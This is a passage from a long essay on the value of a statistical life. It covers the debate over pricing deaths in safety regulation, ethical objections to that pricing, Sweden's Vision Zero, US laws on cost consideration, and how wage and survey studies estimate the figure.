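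His example of what happens when nobody compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save is the General Motors (GM) ignition switch, which could turn a car off while it was moving. In 2007 GM put the cost of a recall at about $100 million, but there is no evidence that anyone estimated how many deaths a recall would prevent. GM recalled the cars in 2014 and eventually attributed 124 deaths to the defect. At DOT's value at the time, $9.2 million per death, the total is $1.14 billion. A recall that prevented only 11 of the deaths would have been worth the cost. GM had also told its employees not to use words such as "defect," "dangerous" and "safety" in memos.

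Like Schwartz, Viscusi blames such silence on carmakers' fear of juries. He tested the idea by giving almost 700 adults eligible for jury service made-up cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety measure. Many wanted to punish the company even when it had used the full VSL. The higher the value it had put on a life, the more they wanted it to pay, because they wanted the award to exceed that value. This is a problem for the accountability argument, because although publishing a price may help the public correct it, a company that expects to face a jury has good reason not to publish one. Viscusi wants the law to shield companies that do the analysis properly.

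Agencies run less risk of that kind, but they face political pressure. President George W. Bush put Graham in charge of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews federal rules. In his 2008 article *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham argues that cost-benefit analysis helped him defend and advance life-saving rules inside a pro-business administration, such as limits on diesel exhaust and on pollution from coal plants. He is judging his own record, and Heinzerling notes that within his first year he sent two rules back to EPA for inadequate analysis.

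Sunstein, who wants regulation undertaken "with a firm sense of its consequences," has admitted that cost-benefit analysis sometimes served as a cover for deregulation. He would presumably add that a stated price makes this easier to detect.

### When companies pay and the public dies

A company that leaves out a safety part saves money, and somebody else may die. Critics ask why the company's savings should count against that person's life at all.

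Defenders answer that the cost of a rule doesn't stay with the company. A carmaker passes the cost of a required part on to its customers, or else to its workers and shareholders. With most car parts, the buyers who pay are also the people the part protects, so the regulator is weighing their money against their own safety. Refusing to compare the two wouldn't move the cost back to the company.

This works less well when one group pays to protect another, as when drivers pay for softer hoods that protect pedestrians. Defenders then rely on a test that *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes as the formal justification for cost-benefit analysis. A program passes if the government could charge each person who benefits less than the protection is worth to them and still cover the cost. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that everybody could be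 better off if the winners compensated the losers. The test doesn't require the winners to pay this compensation, and often they don't. Defenders hope that gains and losses even out over many decisions, which is plausible for road rules but less so for a family that lives beside one factory after another. Graham puts fair treatment of the poor first on his list of reforms.

People also seem to feel differently about risks that others impose on them. Viscusi found that they demand much more money to accept a new risk than they will pay to remove an equal existing one. In theory, the two sums should be nearly the same for a small risk. If people do demand more, a price based on what they would pay is too low for a risk that a company creates without asking them.

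Viscusi would answer the complaint about companies by fining them the VSL for each death. The law capped GM's fine for hiding the ignition defect at $35 million. He would have set it at $1.14 billion in total, although Congress would have to change the law first. If regulators catch only half of such cases, the fine should be twice as high. A company that expected to pay that much would have a reason to prevent every death it could prevent for less than the VSL.

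### What the method needs

The town and the car part satisfy four conditions that the defenders mostly take for granted:

- Each person's risk is small. Wages and car prices record what people accept for risks of perhaps 1 in 10,000 a year, and the VSL formula doesn't hold for much larger ones.
- The risk is known. The regulator has to estimate how many people will die with and without the measure, and people need a fair idea of what they are trading. They often lack one. Viscusi found that smokers put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 37%, when it is between 5% and 10%. If lung cancer were the only danger, an economist who inferred smokers' VSL from the true risk would get a figure about four to seven times too high.
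- The risk is spread over many people, and they don't all die together. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, point out that willingness to pay depends on how risk and wealth are distributed, so the same number of expected deaths can be worth different sums. Separate deaths also leave a record. A measure that prevents 50 road deaths every year soon proves itself, whereas one that removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 50,000 deaths has the same average and will probably show nothing for centuries.
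- The people in danger are the ones who pay. Otherwise the price no longer describes a trade that anyone has made.

The argument from choice depends on all four conditions. The consistency argument doesn't depend on the first or last, because an agency can compare two programs regardless of who pays for them, but it fails if nobody can estimate the deaths. Each condition is open to question for an AI catastrophe. The accountability argument assumes the least, because a bad published figure is still easier to attack than a hidden one. But correcting a figure takes evidence, and DOT could correct its own in 2008 because it had new studies.

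## The case against pricing deaths

The argument from people's own choices assumes that money can measure a death, and that someone who accepts a small risk has accepted its possible consequences. Philosophers and lawyers have attacked both assumptions since the 1970s. Some legislatures have also passed laws that leave out the price of a death.

### The price depends on not knowing who will die

*Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) starts from a strict version of the compensation test behind cost-benefit analysis, in which the winners actually pay the losers. Each loser names the smallest sum that would fully make up for the loss. If the gains are larger than the total of these sums, nobody ends up worse off and the project is a good thing.

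This test leads to the paradox of the known victim. If a project is certain to kill a named man who cannot leave money to anyone, no finite sum can compensate him, because money is no use to him once he is dead. The project fails the test however much good it does. Broome thought this plainly mistaken, since a project that spared millions of people great suffering would not be wrong just because it was bound to kill someone.

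The economist E.J. Mishan had tried to avoid the problem by pricing the risk to each person instead of the death. Broome considered this a trick and asked readers to imagine a government that wants to close the only center that treats a rare, otherwise fatal disease. If the patients know they are ill, they will refuse any sum and the closure fails Mishan's test. If a computer has sealed their names in an unopened box, everyone faces only a small risk and will accept a small sum to bear it, so the closure passes, even though it would kill the same people in both cases.

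Mishan's method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills one known person. If people treat a 1-in-10-million chance of death as no chance at all, the method would assign no cost to killing five people at random in a country of 50 million.

Broome objected that although any one citizen will probably be fine, the government knows that somebody will die, and that this person would refuse any sum of money if she knew she would be the one. He concluded that the valuation that counts is the one made once the effects are known.

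He did not conclude that life has infinite value. If no number of roses could compensate you for a day of rain, he wrote, nobody would infer that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Money is a poor measure of death in the same way that roses are a poor measure of large losses. On his account, the compensation test can show that a project is good but never that it is bad, so it cannot be used to judge any project that kills people.

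The best reply is that people have to choose before they know how things will turn out. Someone who loses a sensible bet wishes she hadn't made it, but the bet was still sensible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of pricing, considers an argument of this kind. According to *Discussion Questions on "Values, Risks and Market Norms"*, a set of course questions on one of her articles, she suggests that people who did not know their own place in society might support the most cost-effective policies.

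Broome's infinite value also arises only when the government causes the death. Suppose the townspeople who would together pay $14.2 million to remove a hazard learn that it will kill exactly one of them, and who she is. She would pay everything she can raise, perhaps $500,000, and the others would pay nothing. A $10 million measure to remove the hazard would therefore pass the compensation test before they learn her name and fail it afterward. Once she is named, the test puts an infinite value on her death if the government causes it, but only about $500,000 on preventing it. A regulator whose job is to prevent deaths has good reason to decide before the names are known. I find Broome's objection much harder to answer where the government creates the danger itself, as in the case of the treatment center.

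In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome says that economists turned to statistical lives to save a method they should have abandoned. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he attacks EPA's 2023 estimate of climate damage, which values lives by what people would pay and makes no adjustment for unequal incomes. He wants governments to compare people's wellbeing directly. They would still weigh deaths against other things, but on a different scale.

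### Goods that people refuse to sell

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), Steven Kelman of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government objected to pricing deaths in money and to much of the weighing of costs against benefits. His main complaint was that economists had adopted a disputed moral theory without noticing. That theory is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall. Kelman's counterexample is an old man in Nazi Germany who wonders whether to speak out against Hitler. He would lose his pension and change nothing, so the costs exceed the benefits, yet few people would say he was wrong to speak. Kelman thinks that duties and rights can outweigh a sum of benefits, and that health and safety rules often involve them.

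He also rejected the evidence behind the price, because studies of dangerous jobs record the choices of people who like risk or have few other options, and the results are then applied to everyone else. Even accurate figures on private choices might be a poor guide to public ones. Some people who are prejudiced in private still support laws against discrimination, and people who are careless about their own safety may similarly want their government to show more respect for life than they do.

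Kelman's most distinctive claim is that putting a price on something can reduce its value. He compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Praise that someone has paid for is worth little, and declaring a thing "not for sale" is one way of protecting its value. Kelman uses this claim to answer the point that every safety budget implies a price anyway. An official who approves a $1 billion rule that saves 100 lives may never have thought about $10 million per life. Others can calculate that figure afterward, but it played no part in her decision, and writing it down in advance might do harm.

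Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that human life and the natural environment are not mere commodities, and that an analysis that treats them as such misses their proper place in public life. On her view, people value things in different ways, and markets suit only some of those ways. *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a course handout, adds the resulting worry that selling some things can make it impossible to value them in any other way. Anderson also finds the claim that workers consider their level of risk "acceptable" ambiguous, because a worker can take a dangerous job out of a need for money without thinking the danger is fair.

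Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling took the case to a wider audience in their 2004 book *Priceless*. They found a dollar value for life offensive, and they also argued that benefits without a price tend to drop out of the calculation while the costs stay in. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* responds that the figure is less mysterious than they suggest. EPA's value of $6.1 million came from studies in which workers who faced an extra 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death earned about $61 more. This explains where the number comes from but doesn't address Kelman's objection to using such wages at all.

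The economist Robert Solow gave a better answer in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), a set of replies to Kelman. Where Kelman objected to "willingness to pay," Solow suggested reading "willingness to sacrifice," since people have to give up other things to get a good one. When a hospital chooses between more beds and more preventive care, it is trading lives against lives, and money is only the unit of measurement. In the same set, the lawyer James DeLong asked Kelman to imagine that removing some pollution from a city's air either lets one asthmatic stay in town while 1,000 workers lose their jobs, or lets 1,000 asthmatics stay while one worker does. Nobody can choose well between jobs and clean air without knowing which case it is. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission added the familiar point that refusing to calculate can lead to deaths.

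Kelman's claim that pricing something cheapens it is the weaker of his objections, because most of his examples are things like friendship and praise, which a sale does spoil. The philosopher Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, points out that few goods are like that. People can think of food as a basic need and still buy spaghetti, and a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth. A VSL is even further from a sale, since nobody uses it to buy or sell a life. Kelman's doubt about private choices holds up better. Solow accepted that adding up individual choices may be a poor measure of what a society would sacrifice, though he called this an error of technique. If he is right, the answer may be a different price, perhaps a higher one.

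### The right not to be harmed

Kelman mentioned in passing that asthmatics may have a right not to suffer so that everyone else can live a little better. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, made the right not to be harmed the center of her case. Suppose one person would pay $10 million to see another dead, and agencies value a life at less than that. Nobody thinks this entitles the first person to shoot the second. Yet when a company's activities kill people, it has become common to argue that the company may continue if stopping would cost more than the deaths are "worth." In Heinzerling's view, this makes a person's life depend on the finances of whoever endangers it.

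She believes the word "statistical" hides how similar the two cases are. A 1993 DOT memo told staff not to write that the department had set the value of life at $2.5 million, and to write instead that, according to economic research, this was a reasonable estimate of what people would pay for safety per statistical life saved.

Heinzerling doubts the usual explanation for treating the cases differently, which is that people care more about victims they can identify. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, yet the response was enormous. City dwellers walk past hungry people they can see. She suspects that people sympathize with victims who resemble them, which would be a poor basis for anybody's rights.

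She accepts that courts put a sum on a death afterward, since giving the family nothing would not honor the idea that life is priceless. She objects to prices set in advance, from which a company can work out how much it need not spend, and to prices that vary with age, health or wealth. One example is the Food and Drug Administration's analysis of its rule on mammograms. The agency took $5 million as the value of a statistical life, from studies mostly of male manual workers aged about 30. It spread that sum over their remaining 44.2 years at a 7% discount rate, which gives $368,000 a year, and adjusted this to $373,000 to account for years spent in ill health. It then used the result to value years of life for women with breast cancer.

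Heinzerling also objects that economists who price only the risk, as they insist they do, leave the death itself out of their sums, because risk and death are separate injuries. This seems to me a mistake. A risk of death is bad mainly because it may end in death, so the resident's $142 already reflects the loss of her life, and a second amount would count it twice.

Her text rests on an equal right to protection from other people and relies little on consent. A closely related argument does rest on consent, and it accounts for much of the appeal of her example. The person who is shot did not consent, and neither did the people who live beside a factory. On this view, a company that endangers them without asking has wronged them, and paying them afterward does not turn the wrong into a trade they agreed to.

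A strict right not to be endangered would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some small risk without their consent. DeLong made a similar point about the slogan that workers have a right to a safe workplace. Safety comes in degrees, and a right for one person imposes a duty on another, which somebody has to pay for. The murderer also differs from the driver because he is trying to kill, and society loses nothing useful by stopping him.

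These replies show that a right against risk can't be absolute, but they don't show that the right is worth exactly the VSL. A law could require someone who endangers other people for profit to spend several times the VSL to prevent a death. Viscusi's evidence on newly imposed risks also supports requiring more than the VSL. DOT uses a single national value, which largely avoids the objection that the method prices lives unequally.

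### Could each person accept the risk beforehand?

Contractualist philosophers, following T.M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. Some have tried to determine which risks people may impose on one another by comparing individual complaints one at a time, instead of adding up costs and benefits. On this view, sparing any number of people a mild headache does not justify leaving one woman to die. This rules out most cost-benefit analysis, and it threatens to rule out much else, including busy roads. Any busy road will eventually kill somebody, and that person's complaint is stronger than that of any commuter who would have a longer drive without the road.

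Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed a way out, which is to judge each person's complaint by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the idea through Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each one with a paralyzed leg.
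- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, and doctors already know which ones.

A contractualist who looks only at outcomes picks vaccine 1, which leaves every child alive but with a paralyzed leg, because losing the use of a leg is not as bad as dying. Frick instead compares each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If full health scores 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, vaccine 1 gives each child 8. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, for an expected score of 9.99. Any parent thinking only of her own child would choose vaccine 2, so Frick chooses it for all of them. He still prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, under which 1,000 known children would die, because nobody could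 tell those children that vaccine 3 was in their interest.

The strongest moral defense of the small trades that the VSL describes is probably that the government can tell the parents of a child who died that, given everything anyone knew, it had done the best thing for that child. This defense does not rely on money. A road rule that raises the price of cars and protects the people who buy them can be defended the same way.

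Frick's test departs from cost-benefit analysis when the risks and the savings fall on different people. Suppose a factory's fumes expose each of 100 neighbors to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and cleaning up the fumes would cost a million customers $20 each. At a VSL of $14.2 million, preventing the expected 0.1 deaths is worth $1.42 million, and the cleanup would cost $20 million, so it fails a cost-benefit analysis. Frick's test compares one neighbor's risk, worth $14,200 at the same VSL, with one customer's $20 loss, so the factory has to clean up, however many customers there are.

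Rüger thinks Frick's approach gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will fire either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but leave those hostages disfigured, with lives that score 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick's approach implies that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so Frick's approach implies that you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference. His case is much like Broome's sealed box, and Frick has no easy answer to it.

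*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a general dilemma for contractualists. Those who judge by actual outcomes find it hard to justify most public policy, while those who judge only by prospects may end up close to cost-benefit analysis. The factory example suggests that judging by prospects still differs somewhat from cost-benefit analysis. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Frick's side also has the problem of explaining why society owes victims compensation if the risk was fair to them beforehand.

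### Which prices the objections reach

Kelman and Anderson think a price is the wrong way to value life, so they would object to one even if everyone at risk had agreed to it. Broome objects to any price that economists infer from people's choices about risk. In his view, consent doesn't justify such a price, because the people who will die don't know they will when they agree. He leaves room for weighing deaths by some other measure.

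Heinzerling's complaint about pricing people in advance also applies to any VSL, but her shooting example applies only when one person harms another. The argument from consent and Frick's test are narrower still. They count against the factory but not against a driver who knowingly buys a cheaper, less safe car for herself. A company that builds a dangerous AI system is more like the factory, since it may endanger people who never bought anything from it.

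### Sweden's Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer a serious injury on the roads. Claes Tingvall, the road-safety official most closely associated with it, wrote with Narelle Haworth in 1999 that society may never trade life and health for other benefits. That principle would rule out the trade between money and small risks of death that underlies the VSL, even for a driver who was happy to make it.

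The policy changed who answers for a crash. Road users still have to obey the law, but the people who design and run the system carry the ultimate responsibility, and if users make predictable mistakes the designers must do more. They work from the force a human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth suggested these top speeds:

| Type of road | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
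| Cars can hit each other from the side at junctions | 50 km/h |
| Cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these collisions is possible | 100 km/h or more |

Designers who want faster traffic must first separate the vehicles. Sweden therefore put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, which cut deaths on those roads by roughly three-quarters. Towns replaced junctions with roundabouts, where cars still collide but at lower speeds and less often at right angles.

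Swedish road deaths fell 58% between 1997 and 2022, from 541 to 227. The government aimed to halve deaths to 270 by 2007, but 471 people died that year. The number fell to 266 in 2010. It is hard to say how much the refusal to price deaths contributed to the decline. In Britain, which did price them, deaths fell 52% over the same 25 years, from 3,599 to 1,711. The United States also priced them and had about 42,000 deaths at both ends of the period, so pricing alone evidently doesn't determine how safe a country's roads become.

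Rune Elvik, a researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued in a 1999 article that a country that pursued Vision Zero at any cost might increase deaths overall. Each further road death costs more to prevent than the last. The money may come out of health care or household budgets, and poorer people die younger. Suppose preventing one more road death costs $100 million and gives the person saved 40 more years of life. The median cost of saving a year of life in Tengs's survey of American measures was $42,000, so the same money could save about 2,400 years.

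Elvik's logic is sound, but it assumes that the money would otherwise do more for people's health. Money saved on one safety measure doesn't automatically go to a better one, as Heinzerling's check of Tengs's figures illustrates. In practice, Sweden has not spent without limit. Its transport planners still use cost-benefit analysis, including a value for a statistical life, to help choose between projects. Vision Zero assigns responsibility and sets the final goal, but how quickly Sweden reaches that goal still depends on budgets.

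### Laws that forbid weighing cost

Some American laws are stricter in refusing to price deaths. Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) distinguishes precautions that are worth their cost from those that are feasible and those that make an activity safe. Congress has used each standard in different laws.

For toxic substances at work, Congress chose feasibility as the test. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells OSHA to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers material impairment of health. In 1978 OSHA limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which causes a disabling disease called brown lung. The industry argued that OSHA should have shown that the benefits justified the cost. In June 1981, four months after Reagan's order on cost-benefit analysis, the Supreme Court rejected this argument by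 five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, usually called the Cotton Dust case. Justice Brennan read "feasible" as "capable of being done." He wrote that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits, and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. Because Congress had made that choice by statute, Reagan's order could not override it.

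The cotton dust rule made feasibility look like a good standard. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, later found that the rule had cost about a third of what OSHA predicted, partly because mills installed faster and cleaner machines. But a feasibility standard can have odd results. A rich industry can afford more protection than a struggling one, so two workers who face the same danger may get different limits. The law also protects a textile worker even if her pay includes something extra for the dust, so Congress refused a price that some workers might have accepted.

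The Clean Air Act protects people who usually have no choice about the pollution they breathe. It tells EPA to set national limits for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health," with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles, and trucking companies and other businesses sued. An appeals court sent the ozone limit back to EPA in 1999, partly because the agency had not considered that ozone might protect people by blocking ultraviolet light. But the court rejected the argument that EPA had to identify the biological mechanism by which particles cause harm before acting.

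In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress would not have hidden such an important power in vague wording. States may still consider cost when they decide which sources of pollution must cut back. EPA has published cost-benefit analyses of its air rules to satisfy the White House, and those analyses put a dollar value on the lives saved until EPA decided in 2026 to stop pricing some deaths.

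Neither law demands zero risk. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court required OSHA to show that a risk was significant before regulating it. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result in *Whitman*, wrote that EPA need not remove every health risk, however slight, at any cost. Regulators therefore have to decide which risks are too small to matter. A factory owner cannot justify leaving a significant risk to workers by showing that it would be expensive to remove. But the law still allows deaths from risks the regulator judged insignificant, even though nobody put a price on those deaths.

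## How the number is estimated, and why it is disputed

DOT may weigh cost when it writes most safety rules, so it needs an estimate of what people will pay for a lower risk of death. Nobody sells a 1-in-100,000 cut in risk by itself, so economists infer its price from other transactions, mainly the wages of dangerous jobs, or ask people in surveys what they would pay in a hypothetical purchase.

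### Extra pay for dangerous work

In a wage-risk study, economists assume that employers have to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a similar safe one. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways. A roofer may earn less than an accountant and still earn more than he would for equally skilled work on the ground. To isolate the extra pay for danger, economists use a regression, which estimates how pay changes with one factor when the others stay the same.

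They begin with data on individual workers' pay, age, schooling and so on. To each worker they attach the death rate in her industry or occupation, or in the two combined. American studies now take the deaths from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), a government count of every death at work. Then they fit an equation like this one:

ln(wage) = a + b·(risk of death) + c·(risk of injury) + d·(age, schooling and so on) + error

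If the risk of death is in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, b is roughly the proportion by which pay rises when one more worker in 100,000 dies. Suppose b comes out at 0.002, which means 0.2% more pay, and the average worker earns $71,000 a year. Then:

VSL = 0.002 × $71,000 × 100,000 = $14.2 million

Each worker gets $142 a year for the extra risk, the same amount each resident of the town would pay to remove hers. The VSL is proportional to b, so it has the same percentage uncertainty. If the standard error of b is 0.0005, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.003, and the VSL could be anywhere from $7 million to $21 million.

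The estimate also depends on how well the researcher accounts for other factors that affect pay. People with few job offers may take dangerous work at low pay, which hides the premium for risk. Some newer studies deal with this by following the same people as they change jobs. A worker's character and schooling don't change when she moves to a riskier job, so they can't explain why her pay rose. DOT adds that workers may misjudge their risk, or may know their own workplace better than the researcher's averages reflect.

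Even a perfect estimate from wage studies would describe only people with jobs. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, these studies mostly miss people aged 65 and over, whom EPA's rules greatly affect, and many of the older studies left out women. EPA has adjusted its value for prices and incomes but has not revisited the evidence since 1997, when it relied on 22 studies from a 1992 book by Viscusi.

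### Asking people directly

In a stated-preference survey, an interviewer might say that 10 in every 100,000 drivers die each year, perhaps with a grid of squares to show how few that is. The interviewer then describes a device that would cut the number to 5 and asks whether the respondent would pay $200 a year for it. Other respondents hear other prices. From the share who say yes at each price, economists estimate the average amount that people would pay. If the average is $300, the VSL is $300 ÷ (5/100,000), or $6 million.

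Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, so economists check the answers with a scope test. They offer some people a device that cuts the risk of death by 10 in 100,000 instead of 5. For changes this small, people should be willing to pay almost exactly twice as much for the larger cut, or $600 instead of $300. If the average is only $360, the VSL is $6 million based on the smaller cut but $3.6 million based on the larger one, and nobody can say which figure is right. Respondents may just be naming a sum that feels reasonable for "more safety."

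DOT bases its value on wages alone, noting that survey answers have not consistently risen in proportion to the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, describe a similar failure in a survey about pesticides on food. People did not offer more to protect a larger household, or less when the illness would come 10 or 20 years later.

Surveys can include retired people and state the risk exactly, and their average results are fairly close to those from studies of real behavior. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* pools 156 studies published since 2009, from rich and poor countries. Surveys in this set averaged $5.1 million, and studies of real behavior averaged $5.7 million. The differences within each type are larger. In OECD's wider comparison of methods, the highest and lowest averages both came from studies of real behavior. Wage studies averaged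 $8.4 million, while studies of what people pay for safer cars, helmets and the like averaged $3.5 million.

Surveys that reported a scope test gave an average value of $6.0 million, compared with $3.7 million for those that didn't. The OECD didn't adjust for other differences between the groups, such as the income of the country, so this doesn't prove that better surveys give higher values. But it is some evidence against the idea that more careful surveys would give much lower ones.

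### The fifteen studies behind the American figure

For its 2013 guidance, DOT convened five economists, who unanimously advised it to use only wage-risk studies from the previous ten years that drew on CFOI. DOT found 15 and rejected six:

- Two gave values it considered implausibly high, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars.
- One measured risk by occupation alone, which is usually less accurate than measuring it by industry.
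- Two gave values only for subgroups of workers.
- One covered only people who drive for a living. That is an odd group for a transport department to leave out, but a narrow one.

The other nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million, which became the official $9.1 million. If DOT had kept all 12 studies that gave an overall figure, the average would have been $12.4 million. Almost all of the difference comes from the two very high estimates. Dropping them was reasonable, since the median of the 12 is about $9.4 million, but that judgment about two papers moved the figure by over $3 million.

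The nine studies are also less independent than they look. All use the same count of deaths, and Viscusi, who sat on the panel, wrote or co-wrote six. DOT took its range from one of those six, a 2012 paper that suggested $4 million to $10 million in 2001 dollars. The averages of the other eight all fall inside that range, but the range is not a confidence interval, and a flaw common to all nine would not show up in it.

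### Results that never reach a journal

A study that finds no extra pay for danger, or finds that dangerous jobs pay less, looks like a failure. The researcher may try another version of the equation, or a journal may reject the paper. If this happens often, the average published estimate is too high, a problem economists call publication bias.

They test for it by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones, using an equation of this kind:

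published VSL = β₀ + β₁·(standard error) + noise

Imprecise studies tend to land further from the true value. If every result were published, they would be too high about as often as too low, and β₁ would be zero. If low results tend to go unpublished, the imprecise studies that remain are mostly too high, and β₁ is positive. The corrected VSL is β₀, the value the equation predicts for a study with no sampling error.

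| Evidence | Effect of the correction | A $10 million average becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-risk studies, 2012 analysis | Cut of 70–80% | $2–3 million |
| Surveys, 2020 analysis | Cut of 90% | $1 million |
| Wage-risk studies using CFOI | Not statistically significant | Little changed |

The wage figure in the top row comes from *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, 2012). The OECD reports the survey figure, which comes from a paper by Clayton Masterman and Viscusi. Viscusi replied to the 2012 result in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, where he found that corrected values are higher in studies that use CFOI and that the bias in those studies is not statistically significant. Kniesner and Viscusi put the corrected average for such studies at $12.0 million in 2022 dollars and say the uncorrected average is only somewhat higher.

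The OECD considered these corrections and applied none. It argues that the method needs standard errors to be independent of the estimates, and that many studies report no standard error, so analysts have to guess it from the estimate itself. In wage studies, the VSL and its standard error are also both multiplied by the same average wage, so a study of well-paid workers tends to have a higher value and a larger error even if nobody has hidden anything. Restricting the OECD data to journal articles raised the global average by only a few hundred thousand dollars. This suggests that journals are not where most weak results are dropped, but researchers can also discard them before circulating a draft.

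The size of the bias in the newer American studies is therefore unsettled. A cut of 80% looks too large for them, because that figure comes mostly from studies with poorer data on risk. But the main evidence that the newer studies are sound comes from an economist who produced many of them. OECD's uncorrected average for the United States is $7.2 million, or roughly $8 million in 2025 prices, which is a little more than half of DOT's $14.2 million.

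### Age and years of life

The wage-based VSL estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi use peak in middle age, even though younger people lose more years of life when they die. The estimates rise from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then fall to $9.4 million at 62. They follow earnings, since young workers have less money to give up for safety.

EPA tested a discount for older people in 2003, when it analyzed the Bush administration's Clear Skies plan to cut air pollution. It expected the plan to prevent 7,900 deaths a year by 2010, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 or over. Valuing every death at $6.1 million gave a benefit of $48.2 billion. EPA also ran the calculation with a value 37% lower for each older person, which reduced the benefit to $34.7 billion. The outcry was about the principle of the discount, but the evidence for it was also poor. The 37% came from a British survey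 in which not every estimate of the age effect was statistically significant.

A more careful way to allow for age is the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), which spreads the VSL over a person's remaining years:

VSLY = r·VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^(−L)]

Here r is the discount rate and L is life expectancy. A 40-year-old American can expect about 39 more years, so at a VSL of $14.2 million, each year is worth about $623,000 at a rate of 3%, $364,000 at zero, and $1.46 million at 10%. A higher rate makes later years count for less, so each year must be valued more highly to reach the same total.

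Viscusi's latest estimate is $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3% discount rate, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Part of his evidence comes from a new method that estimates the value directly from wages, which gives higher figures than dividing a VSL into years. Survey evidence in Hammitt and Tuncel's *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (2023) gives a somewhat lower average of about $500,000.

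At Viscusi's values, the death of a person with five years left to live would count for $2.7 million to $3.7 million, about a fifth to a quarter of the VSL. Adjusting for years lost matters a great deal for air pollution, which kills mostly old people, and much less for road safety. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the adjustment would more than double the cost per life saved of environmental rules but hardly change that of transport rules. They recommend one VSL for nearly all decisions and the VSLY only where a measure extends life very briefly. They also point out that EPA's 2023 climate estimate quietly brought back the senior discount by valuing every remaining year equally. By their calculation, this implies $24.8 million for a newborn and $2.8 million for an 80-year-old.

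The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, adjusted in the other direction. It had commissioned a review of surveys in which parents often seemed willing to pay about twice as much to protect a child as to protect themselves, and in 2023 it proposed doubling the VSL for children to $23.2 million. It had already used the doubled figure to assess a rule about window-blind cords, which can strangle small children, but the rule would have passed the cost-benefit test only if the value were tripled. CPSC issued the rule anyway, since the law didn't require it to pass the test, and a federal appeals court overturned it in 2023.

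The evidence for doubling the value for children was mixed. In a French survey, parents valued a child's safety at 2.6 times their own, but they valued that of other adults in the household at 2.5 times. People may be more generous when they answer for their family. Parents' purchases of car seats and bicycle helmets don't consistently show a premium for children either. Kniesner and Viscusi add that the doubled value would drop by 75% on a child's 18th birthday, but that figure compares CPSC's value for children with the low, wage-based value for 18-year-olds. Under CPSC's own scheme the drop would be 50%, which is still hard to defend.

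CPSC made the policy final in April 2024, with a value of up to about $26 million for minors. It withdrew the policy on February 24, 2026, and returned to one value for all ages. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), a summary of the official notice, the commission feared that courts would strike down its rules and that the policy would give lower priority to protections for older people.

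### Income

Richer people will pay more for safety, so a VSL that followed each person's own choices would protect a rich suburb more than a poor one. DOT avoids this by using one national value. It explains that its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and it also cites unspecified "other policy reasons." But a single value doesn't match what many of the people affected would pay, so a poor driver may have to buy a safety feature that she would have turned down.

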